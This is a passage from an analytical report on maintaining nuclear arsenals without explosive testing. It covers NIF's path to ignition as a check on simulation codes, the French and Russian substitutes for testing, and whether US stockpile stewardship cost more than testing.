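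The disagreement is about how uncertainties add up. Each modification may pass its own check, but the combination has never been tested in a nuclear explosion. In 2021, Frankel and colleagues did not think this justified nuclear testing, but they wanted a standing independent panel in the certification process because the laboratories now judge the quality of their own work.

### Ignition as a test of the codes

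Outsiders can rarely tell how well weapons codes predict, because the results are secret. Scientists at NIF, however, used codes of the same general kind to make a public prediction about something nobody had done, and experiments then showed whether it was right.

When scientists planned NIF, the best radiation-hydrodynamics codes indicated that a laser of attainable size could ignite a capsule. NIF opened in 2009, late and over budget, and its first ignition experiments, in 2011, released only a few kilojoules. NIF missed its 2012 target date for ignition. In a 2016 report, NNSA, which funds NIF, doubted that it would ever reach ignition.

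Better instruments and three-dimensional simulations provided the explanation. Uneven X-rays, tiny flaws in the capsule and details of its construction distorted the implosion far more than anyone had first thought. Reis and colleagues report that even the 110-nanometre-thick plastic membrane holding the capsule in place noticeably disturbed the implosion. Designers had known that defects mattered, but Mark Herrmann, who directed weapons physics at Livermore, told Physics Today that the team "had been blind to some of the defects" in its measurements and had not known which kinds were significant. More shell material was mixing into the fuel than the team had realised, and that cooled the burn.

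In QMU terms, the planners calculated a positive margin for ignition but left out important sources of uncertainty. Nobody had ignited a capsule in a laboratory before, so no experiment had exposed the omission.

Results improved abruptly in August 2021, when a shot released over 1.3 MJ. Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021) put this at 25 times the 2018 record. Attempts to repeat it in 2022 fell short. For the next campaign, the team raised the laser energy from 1.9 to 2.05 MJ and made the capsule's shell about a tenth thicker. Using earlier shots and machine learning, Livermore forecast a better than even chance of success. On 5 December 2022 the capsule released about 3.15 MJ of fusion energy, more than the laser had delivered.

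The table below shows some of the main shots, with figures from Livermore and Physics Today. The last column is the fusion energy divided by the laser energy.

| Date of shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| 30 July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
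| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The two shots of 2025 used the same improved design and almost the same laser energy, but the second released over 70 per cent more energy. Livermore attributes the difference to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. Such a large difference in yield shows that these capsules are still close to the threshold of working, where small flaws have large effects.

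*Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the April 2025 shot was still the record in November 2026. It also describes simulation working much better than it did in NIF's early years. The carbon shell contains a thin layer with a little tungsten, which shields the fuel from premature heating. Simulations indicated that the sharp edges of this layer were setting off the instabilities that mixed shell into fuel. Designers replaced the sharp edges with a gradual rise and fall in tungsten content, and two shots with the new capsule produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the nearest comparable shot with the old one.

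By then, more than ten years of failed and successful shots had corrected the codes' earlier mistakes, and designers were asking about a modest change to a capsule they knew well. The codes had been much less reliable at predicting a kind of implosion that nobody had achieved. NIF's history therefore supports using simulation as a guide near existing data and counts against relying on it alone far outside that data.

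NIF's next upgrade would take it further from its present data. The facility has capped its laser at 1.9 MJ for now because debris from shots was damaging the final optics. NNSA (2026) announced in April that it had approved an upgrade that would raise the maximum from 2.2 to 2.6 MJ. Livermore expects the upgraded facility to reach yields above 30 MJ and, if Congress funds it, to begin operating in 2032. Those yields would be more than three times the record, and the forecast depends on many of the same codes.

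### What a test record adds

The usual answer to worries about simulation is that a warhead, unlike a NIF capsule, has a test record. Designers of the first NIF capsules had no successful laboratory ignition to correct their codes against. A designer assessing a deployed warhead can check whether the code reproduces the nuclear tests of that design and, where it doesn't, look for the error.

Warheads also have an advantage in their physics. According to Jeanloz, once a primary releases enough energy, it drives the secondary to full or nearly full yield under a wide range of conditions. A small error in predicting the primary's output does no harm as long as the actual output stays above that threshold. The comparison with NIF is unfair to warhead designers in this respect, because NIF had little energy to spare and its capsules began below the threshold for ignition.

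The test record is less informative than the number of tests suggests, however. NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, by a former chief scientist of NNSA, defends stewardship but points out that past tests used special devices fitted with instruments, not the exact weapons in service. Designers usually planned tests to succeed, so the data show little about where a design begins to fail, and estimating a margin requires knowing that.

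During the testing years, confident analysis also sometimes missed something important. An underground effects test wrecked the heat shield of the Mk 12, a re-entry vehicle that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere, through mechanisms that analysts had overlooked. A 1987 report to Congress listed fifteen weapon types in which faults of yield or safety were found after deployment. Given the National Academies' review of such faults, they are a weak argument for resuming tests, but they show that a design can have serious problems its makers didn't expect when its development leaves gaps.

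The test record is therefore the strongest evidence for a warhead that stays close to its tested form, and it becomes weaker evidence with each change. The laboratories took this into account in their plans, drawn up after 2005, for a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which Congress never allowed them to develop. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* explains that they proposed to start with designs that had already undergone nuclear tests and to build in extra margin, so that certification would not have to rest on simulation alone.

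## How did France and Russia replace their tests?

The American laboratories had to work out how to maintain warheads that nobody had meant to keep for decades, and they did so only after they had stopped testing. French designers anticipated this problem and used their last tests to prepare for it. They later replaced their old warheads with new ones close to a design they had tested. Russia, as far as outsiders can tell, relies mainly on its factories and remakes its warheads at fairly short intervals.

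### The tests that ended French testing

The weapons directorate of the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, designs France's warheads. On 8 April 1992 Prime Minister Pierre Bérégovoy told parliament that France would suspend its tests in the Pacific, according to CEA's *Les grands enjeux pour la France de l’arrêt des essais nucléaires* (2026). President François Mitterrand wrote to the leaders of the other four recognised nuclear powers the same day, proposing that they interrupt their tests too. The directorate had begun preparing in 1991 under a programme called PALEN, a French abbreviation for "preparation for a limitation of nuclear tests". But the moratorium came sooner than the planners expected, according to the directorate's own history, CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016).

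PALEN's first aim was to design "robust" warheads, which perform much the same even if their parts vary slightly or the designers have modelled some of the physics poorly. In the terms the Americans later adopted, these warheads have a large margin. That margin means they are not the lightest or most powerful designs possible.

On 13 June 1995 the new president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of tests, to end by May 1996. Faure (1995) described its three purposes in *Défense nucléaire, espace et services communs*, a Senate opinion on the defence budget. One test would complete the qualification of the TN75, a warhead for submarine missiles, which the moratorium had interrupted. Others would prove the robust designs. The rest were physics experiments in which designers varied the parameters of a device and measured the effects with a full set of instruments, to provide data for checking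 later computer codes. Faure wrote that most of the series served simulation. He expected eight tests at most, and France fired six between September 1995 and January 1996.

Faure was defending a decision that had set off protests across the Pacific, but his account matches what the directorate published twenty years later. Roger Baleras, who headed the directorate at the time of the moratorium, had obtained permission to try out the robust principle in nuclear tests before testing ended for good. Calibrating simulations was therefore one real purpose of the series, but the TN75 test was ordinary weapons development.

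Some French critics of the final test series had suggested getting simulation techniques from the United States instead. Faure replied that the two countries used different technologies and that France could not let its deterrent depend on another state. He also claimed that extending the 1992 moratorium would have made the French force obsolete. Outsiders cannot check this claim. The American laboratories were giving up tests without a similar final series, but they had about five times as many past tests to draw on.

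After its last test, France dismantled its Pacific test site, which no other recognised nuclear power has done, and closed the plants that made plutonium and uranium for weapons. It therefore gave up much more of its ability to resume testing than the United States did.

### The Simulation programme

France replaced its tests with a programme called Simulation, which the directorate divides into weapons physics, numerical simulation and experimental validation. As in the American programme, laboratory experiments check the codes one part at a time. CEA calls the old nuclear tests irreplaceable because only they can check the whole chain at once.

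French designers vouch for a warhead using the current "guarantee standard", a fixed set of codes together with the input data and the rules for using them. The directorate went through three such standards between 1996 and 2016, each more precise than the last. Its computers also became faster, going from 5 teraflops in 2001 to 1.3 petaflops in 2010, when the programme had 20,000 times the computing power it had in 1996. Their successor, EXA1, passed 100 petaflops in the early 2020s, according to CEA's *La simulation au service de la garantie de la fiabilité* (2026), but is still much slower than the American El Capitan.

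France built Airix, an X-ray machine like DARHT at Los Alamos, to study the first moments of an implosion. Airix ran from late 1999 until 2012. Engineers then moved it to Epure, a new facility at Valduc in Burgundy, which opened in 2014 with a single line of sight. France planned to add two more lines of sight by 2022 so that physicists could photograph one implosion from several angles or at several instants. The first experiments at Epure, in 2015, gave precise data on weapon materials, including plutonium.

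Britain pays half the cost of building and running Epure under a 2010 treaty with France. The treaty also provides for a joint technology centre at Aldermaston in England, and each country keeps the results of its experiments to itself.

The Laser Mégajoule, near Bordeaux, is the French counterpart of the National Ignition Facility (NIF). In 1995 the plan was for 240 beams delivering 1.8 megajoules, with the first shots in 2003. The directorate settled on 176 beams and about 1.3 megajoules, and carried out the first experiments in October 2014. *Le laser Megajoule* (2024) reports that 88 beams were working in 2024 and delivered up to 330 kilojoules, about a sixth of the energy that NIF used in its first successful ignition shot. *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship’s science diminish global security?* (Prager and Córdova Carrizales, 2026) describes the laser's capabilities as comparable to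 NIF's, which is roughly true of its design but not of the energy it delivered in 2024.

The dates suggest that the laser, France's most expensive facility, contributed little to the country's current warheads, although the directorate describes it as indispensable for checking the nuclear phase of an explosion. The new airborne warhead entered service in 2009, five years before the laser's first experiment, and the new submarine warhead followed in 2016, when only a small part of the laser was working. The designers did have data from the last nuclear tests and a four-beam prototype of the laser, on which they ran about forty series of experiments from 2003. They also had Airix, where they did all the radiographic work for both warheads. The laser's main value is for future warheads.

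CEA also uses the laser and Epure to train people, which it considers the main difficulty for a country without nuclear tests. In France too, designers once had to succeed in several nuclear tests before vouching for a weapon. Today apprentices predict the results of laboratory experiments, each of which resembles one phase of a weapon's operation. They still learn from real measurements, but they never see a prediction of the whole sequence tested.

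### What it cost

The directorate says that public investment in Simulation was about €7 billion over twenty years, or some €350 million a year, and that the programme met its targets for time, performance and cost. President François Hollande praised it in similar terms in 2015. Parliamentary records show a more mixed result.

In 1995 Faure reported an estimate of 6 billion francs for the laser alone, about €0.9 billion at the later conversion rate. The military plan for 1995 to 2000 set aside about 10 billion francs for all of PALEN, and Faure was sure the total would be higher. The government later told the lower house of parliament that public investment in building the laser came to more than €3 billion over fifteen years. France paid around three times the first estimate, partly because of inflation, for a smaller machine that started eleven years late.

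Some of the delay was deliberate. François Cornut-Gentille, a deputy who followed the project closely, noted in a written question that the defence ministry had counted the postponement of the laser to 2014 among its savings (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 115881*). In another, he complained of major technical and budgetary difficulties (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 44343*). The claim that Simulation kept to its schedule is therefore true only of the revised schedule.

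François Geleznikoff, then head of the directorate, made the strongest official claim about cost. At a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. François Geleznikoff, directeur des applications militaires du CEA* (2018), he said that simulation had cut the cost of guaranteeing the weapons by 60 per cent compared with the testing years. He was citing a 2000 assessment by the defence ministry's economic observatory. Construction of the main laser, the programme's largest single item, did not begin until 2003, so the assessment had to rely on forecasts of its cost. The figure also covers only the cost of guaranteeing warheads, which is a small part of the cost of a nuclear force.

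Geleznikoff also quoted the Cour des comptes, the national audit court. In the passage he read out, the court praises the way the defence ministry and the CEA divide their work but does not assess value for money. He told the deputies that the United States spent far more for a similar result, but gave no figure. The American programme has to cover several times as many warheads and more types of them, so the comparison is weak evidence about efficiency. The Assemblée nationale heard in 2019 that his directorate had spent about €1.5 billion in 2018, including work on naval reactors.

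### Two warheads without a test of their own

France has replaced both its airborne and its submarine warheads since 1996. The new airborne warhead, the TNA, is carried by a missile launched from Rafale fighters, and the new submarine warhead, the TNO, by the M51 missile. They were introduced in 2009 and 2016 respectively (CEA, 2018). France never exploded either warhead in its final form.

France replaces its warheads rather than extending their lives because of how it maintains them. Technicians change components that wear out early but leave the nuclear charge alone. Geleznikoff said that after somewhat more than twenty years, the materials have changed so much that the directorate can no longer guarantee the weapon's safety or performance. France then builds a new one. The end of testing was another reason to replace the older warheads, because they had small performance margins and the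 robust ones would be easier to guarantee.

The designers had to show that the differences between the device they had exploded and the warhead they wanted to build did not matter. Small differences and a large margin made this easier. The American laboratories used the same reasoning for the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The French government went ahead with its warhead, but Congress did not go ahead with the American one.

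The limits of this method depend partly on definitions. A government white paper of 2008, which CEA quotes, states that Simulation is for adapting existing nuclear weapons to ageing, to changes in enemy defences and to advances in science and technology, not for developing new families of weapons. Geleznikoff told the Assemblée nationale that his directorate would be able to design and guarantee an airborne warhead for very fast or stealthy missiles if the government chose one. Under the white paper's definition, a warhead for a missile that flies quite differently could count as an adaptation. The programme also does not determine the size of the arsenal. On 2 March 2026 the president announced that France would increase its number of warheads, as the campaign group ICAN France (2026) recounts in a letter to members of parliament. Unless France reopens the plants it closed, the material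 for the additional warheads will have to come from its existing stock.

### What outsiders know about Russia

Russia kept up the Soviet moratorium, signed the CTBT in 1996 and ratified it in 2000. Prager and Córdova Carrizales list Russia among the states with programmes similar to the American one, but the details of Russia's programme are much harder to establish than those of France's. France publishes the minutes of parliamentary hearings, and successive heads of the test-ban organisation have visited its facilities. GAO and JASON review American warheads. Russia has no published equivalent, so most of what follows comes from Russian officials or foreign specialists' estimates.

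Russian officials have acknowledged since the 1990s that their scientists carry out subcritical experiments at Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where the Soviet Union conducted its last tests. They say these experiments release no nuclear energy. Part of the American intelligence community had concluded by 2019 that Russia was also setting off very small nuclear explosions, which Russia denies. In 2023 satellite images showed what the analyst Jeffrey Lewis called "worrisome levels of activity" at the Russian, Chinese and American sites (Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* collects his work on the subject). Such images cannot show whether the allegation is true, because tunnelling and new buildings would be expected both from a larger subcritical programme and from preparations for a nuclear test.

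The older of Russia's two weapons design laboratories is in the closed city of Sarov. Officials there announced a computer of about one petaflop in 2011, roughly the power that France had reached a year earlier. Sarov is also building a fusion laser with 192 beams. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, gives its planned energy as 2.8 megajoules and reported starting up the first module in 2020. The planned energy is higher than NIF's, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Rosatom's is for green light, while NIF delivers ultraviolet, which heats a hohlraum more effectively. The French experience also shows that a single module is a long way from a working facility.

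Foreign specialists generally think that Russia's confidence in its warheads rests more on regularly remaking them than on any of this. Soviet designers gave warheads short guaranteed lives, and the factories took them back, recycled the plutonium and rebuilt them. Estimates of the present cycle usually fall between ten and fifteen years. Russia does not publish the figure or say how closely a rebuilt warhead matches the original.

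The way the Soviet Union tested may have favoured this approach. In 1988 an American delegation visited the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan and saw a shaft about three feet across, prepared for a coming test. The former diplomat who accompanied the delegation recalls in the CISAC comment that American shafts were typically eight to ten feet wide, which left far more room for instruments above the device. If the Soviet shaft was typical, the 715 Soviet tests each produced fewer measurements than American tests did, so Russia has less data to check a code against. That would give its laboratories good reason to keep making what they know has worked. This is an inference from one visit, and no Russian source confirms it.

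Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT on 2 November 2023, when President Vladimir Putin signed a law that both houses of parliament had passed in October. The government presented the withdrawal as putting Russia on the same footing as the United States, and did not claim that Russian warheads needed testing. Russian officials still say that they would test only if the United States did, though one in the foreign ministry told the state news agency TASS that he saw indirect signs of American preparations. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence of whether Russia's substitutes for testing work.

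Prager and Córdova Carrizales cite analysts of satellite images who say China is building an unannounced laser fusion site at Mianyang, with an experimental bay about 50% larger than NIF's.

### Studying, over-designing or rebuilding

Each of the three main approaches needs something different to stay available.

| State | What happens to a warhead | What the state must keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
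| United States | Engineers refurbish it and scientists study how it ages | Laboratories, fast computers and samples of old material | Small changes may add up to a fault that nobody predicted |
| France | A new one, close to a robust design that France has tested, replaces it after 20 years or more | The data from the last tests, designers and a modest production line | Nobody has exploded the warhead in its final form |
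| Russia | Factories rebuild it every 10 to 15 years, by foreign estimates | Factories, materials and unchanged methods | Manufacturing may drift from the tested original |

The equation for a pit's life, *T* = (*M* − *U*) / *S*, shows how the three countries' approaches differ. The invented primary used earlier, with a margin of 6, an uncertainty of 5 and a yearly loss of 0.05, lasts 20 years. American scientists would try to learn more about it, and if their experiments cut the uncertainty from 5 to 4, its credible life would double to 40 years. French designers would start from a more robust primary, and a margin of 10 with the original uncertainty would give 100 years. A Russian factory would keep the design and remake it every 15 years, when the margin would have fallen only to 5.25, still above the uncertainty, and the new copy would start again at 6.

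Rebuilding therefore depends least on science facilities. A state that remakes its pits every 15 years has little need to know whether they would last 85 years or 150, a question American laboratories have studied for most of the stewardship period. The weakness of rebuilding is that it relies on exact copying. If a supplier closes or a worker with an unwritten skill retires, the new warhead differs from the tested one, and the difference adds to *U* as a new part does in an American refurbishment. Soviet-style production therefore works as a substitute for testing only as long as the factories change very little. Russia's investment in Sarov suggests that its government does not consider rebuilding sufficient, although the laser there may also serve fusion research, recruitment, prestige or the design of new weapons.

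France put two warheads into service before its main laser was contributing much, which showed that a large design margin can substitute for a good deal of knowledge. But it first had to prove the robust design principle in nuclear tests. A state that stops testing before it has proved a robust design cannot get one this way later, and would have to look for something similar among its older tested designs.

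A country that spends less on laboratories has to spend more on factories. Outside estimates put Russia's stockpile at roughly 4,300 warheads, and rebuilding all of them on a 15-year cycle would mean making nearly 290 a year. France had fewer than 300 warheads when Geleznikoff spoke, each with a life of at least 20 years, so it needed to make about 15 a year at most. The United States had no pit factory in the 1990s, so it could not have followed Russia's example then. A government that has to make hundreds of warheads a year to maintain its arsenal can also enlarge it quickly by delaying the dismantling of old warheads.

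## Did stockpile stewardship cost less than testing?

Stockpile stewardship did not cost less than testing in the United States. Spending began at roughly the level of the testing years and later rose far above it. But much of the later growth paid for factories and rebuilt warheads, which the country would probably have needed even if it had continued testing. Judging the cost of the substitutes for testing therefore requires separating them from the rest of the weapons budget.

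### What the testing years cost

The planners' figure for stewardship, $4 billion to $5 billion a year, was about the cost of the nuclear testing programme, according to Reis and colleagues. The tests alone cost far less. George Miller, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, gives the 1985 testing budget as $548 million in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025). That is about $800 million in 1996 prices (conversions in this section use the consumer price index). The planners must have meant the cost of the whole warhead complex, including its laboratories and factories as well as the test site.

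Several writers have estimated what that complex cost in an average Cold War year. Mosher did so in 1997 for the Congressional Budget Office. The others were critics of stewardship. Greg Mello, Andrew Lichterman and William Weida published *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade* in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 1999. Civiak wrote *Managing the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2000) for Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group based in Livermore, after more than ten years as a White House budget examiner whose duties included the stewardship programme. Paine's *Coddling the Nuclear Weapons Complex* discussed the budget request for 2005. Budget years here are American fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

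| Estimate | Cold War average per year, as published | In 1996 prices | How stewardship compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosher | $3.7 billion (1996 prices) | $3.7 billion | 13% lower, on the plan for 1997 to 2010 |
| Mello, Lichterman and Weida | About $4 billion (1999 prices) | $3.8 billion | 13% higher, on the request for 2000 |
| Civiak | $3.8 billion (2000 prices) | $3.5 billion | 29% higher, on his forecast for the next five to ten years |
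| Paine | $4.2 billion (about 2004 prices) | $3.5 billion | 35% higher, on spending in 2004 |

Adjusted for inflation, the four averages are within about 10% of each other. The planners' benchmark was higher than all four, probably because the planners had in mind the 1980s, when President Reagan's modernisation programme raised spending.

The last column varies mainly because the writers compared the average with different stewardship budgets. Mosher used a planned budget and left tritium out of both sides of the comparison. The critics used later budgets, which already exceeded the plan. Mello and his co-authors used an average that includes waste management, which the stewardship budget does not, so a like-for-like comparison would show a rise of more than 13 per cent.

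Even Mosher's plan exceeded the budgets of most years in the 1950s and 1970s, when the United States was designing and building new weapons. Supporters of the programme told him that a dollar now bought less work because the laboratories had to document their compliance with safety and environmental rules and undergo frequent reviews. That may be true, but the same requirements would have raised the cost of testing too.

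All these averages mix work that the test ban changed with work that it did not. Engineers have to take warheads apart for inspection and replace worn components with or without nuclear testing. A fairer comparison is between the old testing budget and spending on the activities that replaced testing. In 1997, by Mosher's account, the fusion programme received nearly $370 million, the Nevada site $162 million and the new supercomputing initiative $152 million, while new facilities and other capital improvements took about $90 million. These total about $770 million, close to the $800 million that testing cost in 1985.

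The match is only rough. The laboratories already had fusion lasers before the halt, and 1985 was a much busier year for testing than 1991, when the United States fired only eight tests. Miller does not say whether his figure includes the warheads or the designers' salaries. Still, the figures support the planners' warning not to expect a saving.

### The price of the new machines

The substitutes soon cost more than that. In 1997 the Department of Energy expected to build the fusion laser NIF for $1.2 billion, bring it into full operation in 2003 and run it for $116 million a year. By 2004 the official cost had reached $3.5 billion and the completion date had moved to 2008. According to Paine, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, put the true cost at $5.2 billion because it also counted the development of fuel capsules and instruments. Miller says that NIF now costs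 about $400 million a year to run. Adjusted for inflation, the 1997 forecast is about $230 million a year.

DARHT, the X-ray machine at Los Alamos, was a $30 million upgrade in the 1988 budget request. Its price was $199 million in Mosher's paper and $327 million in a 2003 review by the department's inspector general, who did not expect it to be fully working until June 2004. The 2005 budget request reported electrical breakdowns in the second line of sight and scheduled the first stockpile experiment using both lines for 2007. At Sandia, a proposed $51 million refit of a microelectronics laboratory became a $519 million complex within about two years.

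Computing exceeded its projected cost by more than any of the buildings did. Mosher assumed that the supercomputing initiative would continue at roughly $200 million a year. Paine counted at least $4.75 billion in weapons computing spending from 1996 to 2004, or more than $500 million a year, although he may have included some work that Mosher placed elsewhere. By comparison, NIF's official overrun of $2.3 billion, spread over the eleven years to 2008, comes to about $200 million a year.

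For 2005 the government requested $740 million for weapons computing and $492 million for fusion. In 1996 prices, these two requests alone came to about $1 billion, more than the 1985 testing budget. From about 2005, the substitutes clearly cost more than the tests had.

### Research and factories

The whole weapons budget has grown much faster than the part that replaced tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE's FY27 Budget Request* gives $20.4 billion for weapons activities in 2026 and $27.4 billion requested for 2027, with another $3.9 billion from a 2025 tax and spending law. The Cold War average was a little under $8 billion in today's prices. Current budgets include some items that Mosher left out, such as tritium, but these are too small to explain the difference.

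The account closest to stewardship in the narrow sense is stockpile research, technology and engineering. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $3.2 billion for it in 2025 and $3.3 billion in 2026, plus $368 million from the 2025 law. For 2027 the administration has asked for $4.6 billion, 38 per cent more than the regular 2026 budget. Congress provided $1.7 billion for stewardship in 1997, or about $3.4 billion in 2025 prices. Until the latest request, research spending had done little more than keep up with inflation since the programme's early years. The comparison somewhat understates today's spending, because the 1997 figure included costs of running the Nevada site that now partly fall under other headings.

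Some of the new money has little to do with replacing tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports that the research account would include $499 million for a "rapid and advanced capabilities" programme, whose tasks include designing and prototyping new systems and speeding up their delivery. Without that programme, the request for the account is about $4.1 billion.

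Production takes much more money. The 2027 request includes $8.8 billion to modernise the factories, 65 per cent more than in 2026, and $6.5 billion to maintain and rebuild warheads. The Department of Energy plans to run seven warhead modernisation programmes at once and to be able to make 80 pits a year as close to 2030 as possible. The main building of the pit factory in South Carolina is expected to cost $23.5 billion (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026), more than three times NIF's official price after adjusting for inflation.

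A country that still tested its weapons would probably have faced these bills too. Pits age at the same rate in either case, and the old pit factory closed in 1989, three years before the last test. A country that tested in order to develop new designs would also want new pits for them. When Civiak estimated in 2000 what a return to testing would cost, he assumed slightly more spending on pits and other nuclear parts than under stewardship. The rise in production spending is therefore a poor measure of what the test ban cost.

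Congress may not fund the full request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), the administration asked for $32.8 billion for the whole agency, which also covers naval reactors and non-proliferation. Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Pass Energy And Water Bill With Less NNSA Funds* reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved $27 billion.

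### Would a smaller programme have been enough?

Critics argued from the start that the United States could maintain its warheads without testing for much less money than the stewardship program required. They wanted engineers to inspect weapons closely and replace worn parts with copies of the originals. On this view, the laboratories did not need to understand every effect of a crack if a factory could replace the cracked part.

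Mosher estimated the cost of a version he called minimal stewardship. It would have cancelled every new experimental facility except DARHT and ended all activity at the Nevada site. It would also have spent a fifth more on developing better ways to inspect weapons and made nuclear components at up to twice the planned rate. He found that it would save $1 billion in 1998, mostly because Congress would not have to fund NIF, but only $3.3 billion by 2010, out of a planned $61 billion.

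The saving was small because new facilities would take less than a tenth of the stewardship budget, and most of the rest paid for running the three laboratories. The extra components also cost money. Mosher's version kept a proposed tritium accelerator, which would cost $5.4 billion to build, because the accelerator's supporters did not want civilian reactors to serve the weapons programme.

Mello, Lichterman and Weida expected to save far more, about $2.6 billion a year out of a request of $4.5 billion, because they would also have ended most of the weapons research. They argued that the warheads were already reliable and that existing computers could support them. In 1992, when the laboratories were still designing and testing weapons, a year's weapons calculations needed the equivalent of about five Cray supercomputers. By 1999 the amount of calculation had grown 1,400-fold. The three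 authors concluded that the programme's real purpose was to design new weapons, and that the laboratories were given its budget in return for accepting the test ban.

Civiak compared five ways of managing the stockpile, with the likely yearly cost of each over the next five to ten years.

| Option | What the laboratories and factories would do | Cost per year (2000 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive arms reduction | Top up tritium and replace short-lived parts, but retire weapons that fail | $1.7 billion |
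| Curatorship | Replace other parts only when inspection shows decay, copying the originals | $2.7 billion |
| Remanufacturing | Replace all parts on a schedule, before they decay | $3.9 billion |
| Stockpile stewardship | Follow the department's programme | $4.9 billion |
| Return to testing | Keep nearly all of stewardship and add two to four tests a year | $5.1 billion |

Civiak preferred curatorship, which would have cut spending on science and technology by two-thirds. He admitted that its main risk is that a weapon may already have stopped working properly by the time inspectors notice decay in a part.

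Defenders of the larger programme answered that somebody has to decide whether a fault matters. They told Mosher that without the tools to judge, the laboratories would be more likely to lose confidence in a weapon and ask for a test. They also feared that inspection and repair would not attract good scientists. Miller's main public example of the science's achievements is the "energy balance" problem. From the 1960s, simulations of some nuclear tests seemed to violate the conservation of energy, and the laboratories found out why only after testing had ended. A curator could reply that those weapons had worked in the tests whether or not anyone could account for all their energy. The solution matters much more for changing a design than for maintaining one.

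Later events favour each side on different points. The critics expected pits to last at least half a century, and studies of aged plutonium have since supported much longer lives. That evidence came largely from metal samples and did not depend on ignition at NIF. Paine noted in 2004 that the laboratories, faced with delays to their big machines, were gradually returning to the engineering approach the critics had recommended.

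But closing the Nevada site would have ended the underground experiments that JASON now wants the laboratories to use on old plutonium. The cheap options also depended on the ability to make new parts if inspection found decay. In 2000 Civiak reported the department's projection that a larger pit factory would cost from $600 million to more than $3 billion, depending on its size and location. The price of the South Carolina factory suggests that a country that relied on replacement instead of research might have faced a large cost later, unless its old pits lasted long enough that it didn't need a factory.

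Much of the disagreement is about how much confidence in the warheads is enough. Paine argued that a warhead whose secondary failed would still explode with the force of a few kilotons, enough to deter a small nuclear power. A government that accepts this argument needs much less research than one that wants each warhead to deliver its full yield.

### Would a few tests be cheaper?

In a September 2025 piece for the National Institute for Public Policy, which Miller quotes, Mark Schneider calls stewardship costly and less effective than even minimal testing. He claims that one year's running cost of the fusion laser would cover restarting testing and enough tests to assure the whole stockpile and allow new weapons.

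Miller replies that NIF costs about $400 million a year, whereas the 1985 testing budget would be $1.65 billion in today's money. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since that budget paid for a full programme and Schneider proposes only a few tests. The United States conducted 20 tests in 1984, and at a similar rate the 1985 budget comes to roughly $80 million a test in today's money.

Corey Hinderstein, a former senior NNSA official, recently gave a slightly higher estimate of more than $100 million for even a simple underground test, according to The Independent's *Trump push to test nuclear weapons will hit Americans with staggering price*. She said the test would need a new vertical shaft to avoid disrupting other work at the site. At that price, NIF's yearly running cost would pay for at most four simple tests, not counting preparation.

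Nobody has a firm figure for the cost of preparing to test. In 1997 the department spent about $65 million a year, roughly $130 million in today's prices, on staying ready to test. The other $100 million of the Nevada site's budget paid for security and infrastructure that the department said it would need even if the site closed. The 2005 budget request included $30 million to improve readiness. These sums were for an existing capability, and rebuilding one could cost much more, because few people who have run a nuclear test are still working.

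Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, thought the government could carry out a "stunt" in perhaps a year by taking a weapon from the reserve, stripping it down and setting it off without worrying about the data. A test that gives designers useful measurements takes more preparation. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, American scientists carried out very small "hydronuclear" tests, with a nuclear yield no greater than that of four-tenths of a pound of explosive. Miller considers such tests unreasonably expensive for the data they provide and thinks subcritical experiments with good instruments are more useful.

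Schneider's strongest argument is that testing would shorten and simplify the rebuilding of warheads, where far more money is at stake than at NIF. Miller blames delays in that work on weak factories and slow management. He recalls joining the design group for a bomb called the B77 in 1974, when its first secondary failed to perform as expected. Under his leadership, the group designed, built and tested a completely new one, at nearly full yield, in about four months. He attributes the speed to capable factories, sensible risk-taking and a clear chain of authority. The story also supports Schneider's argument, because Miller's group learned from testing that the first design was wrong and the second was right.

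Miller helped create stewardship and once ran the programme that built NIF, so he has reasons to defend both. But he has not always opposed testing, since in 1992 he told Congress that further limits on it would be imprudent.

Whether a few tests would save money depends on what other work the government stopped. Civiak estimated that returning to testing would cost $200 million a year more than stewardship, because he assumed that the science would continue. He cut $200 million from computing, since new test data would replace some of the laboratory experiments used to check the codes, and added $100 million for the Nevada site. Higher spending on design, certification and production more than cancelled the saving. His allowance for Nevada may be too low. At Hinderstein's price of $100 million each, two to four tests would cost $200 million to $400 million today, or about $110 million to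 $210 million in the prices Civiak used.

A government could instead run a curatorship programme, give up most of the science and fire a few tests a year. On Civiak's figures, that would cost about $3 billion, much less than stewardship. The saving comes entirely from giving up the science, because curatorship without tests would cost even less, at $2.7 billion.

The tests would also add only limited confidence. Four tests a year, shared among about seven warhead types, would reach each type about once every two years, still far too seldom for statistics. Civiak rated a return to testing above stewardship for reliability, but he gave the same top rating to remanufacturing, which needs no tests and costs $1.2 billion a year less. Miller doubts that a few demonstrations would make designers more careful. He thinks the weapons would probably work, so the tests might leave designers overconfident,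 which he considers the main risk at the laboratories already.

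## Did the substitutes win consent for the halt and keep it in place?

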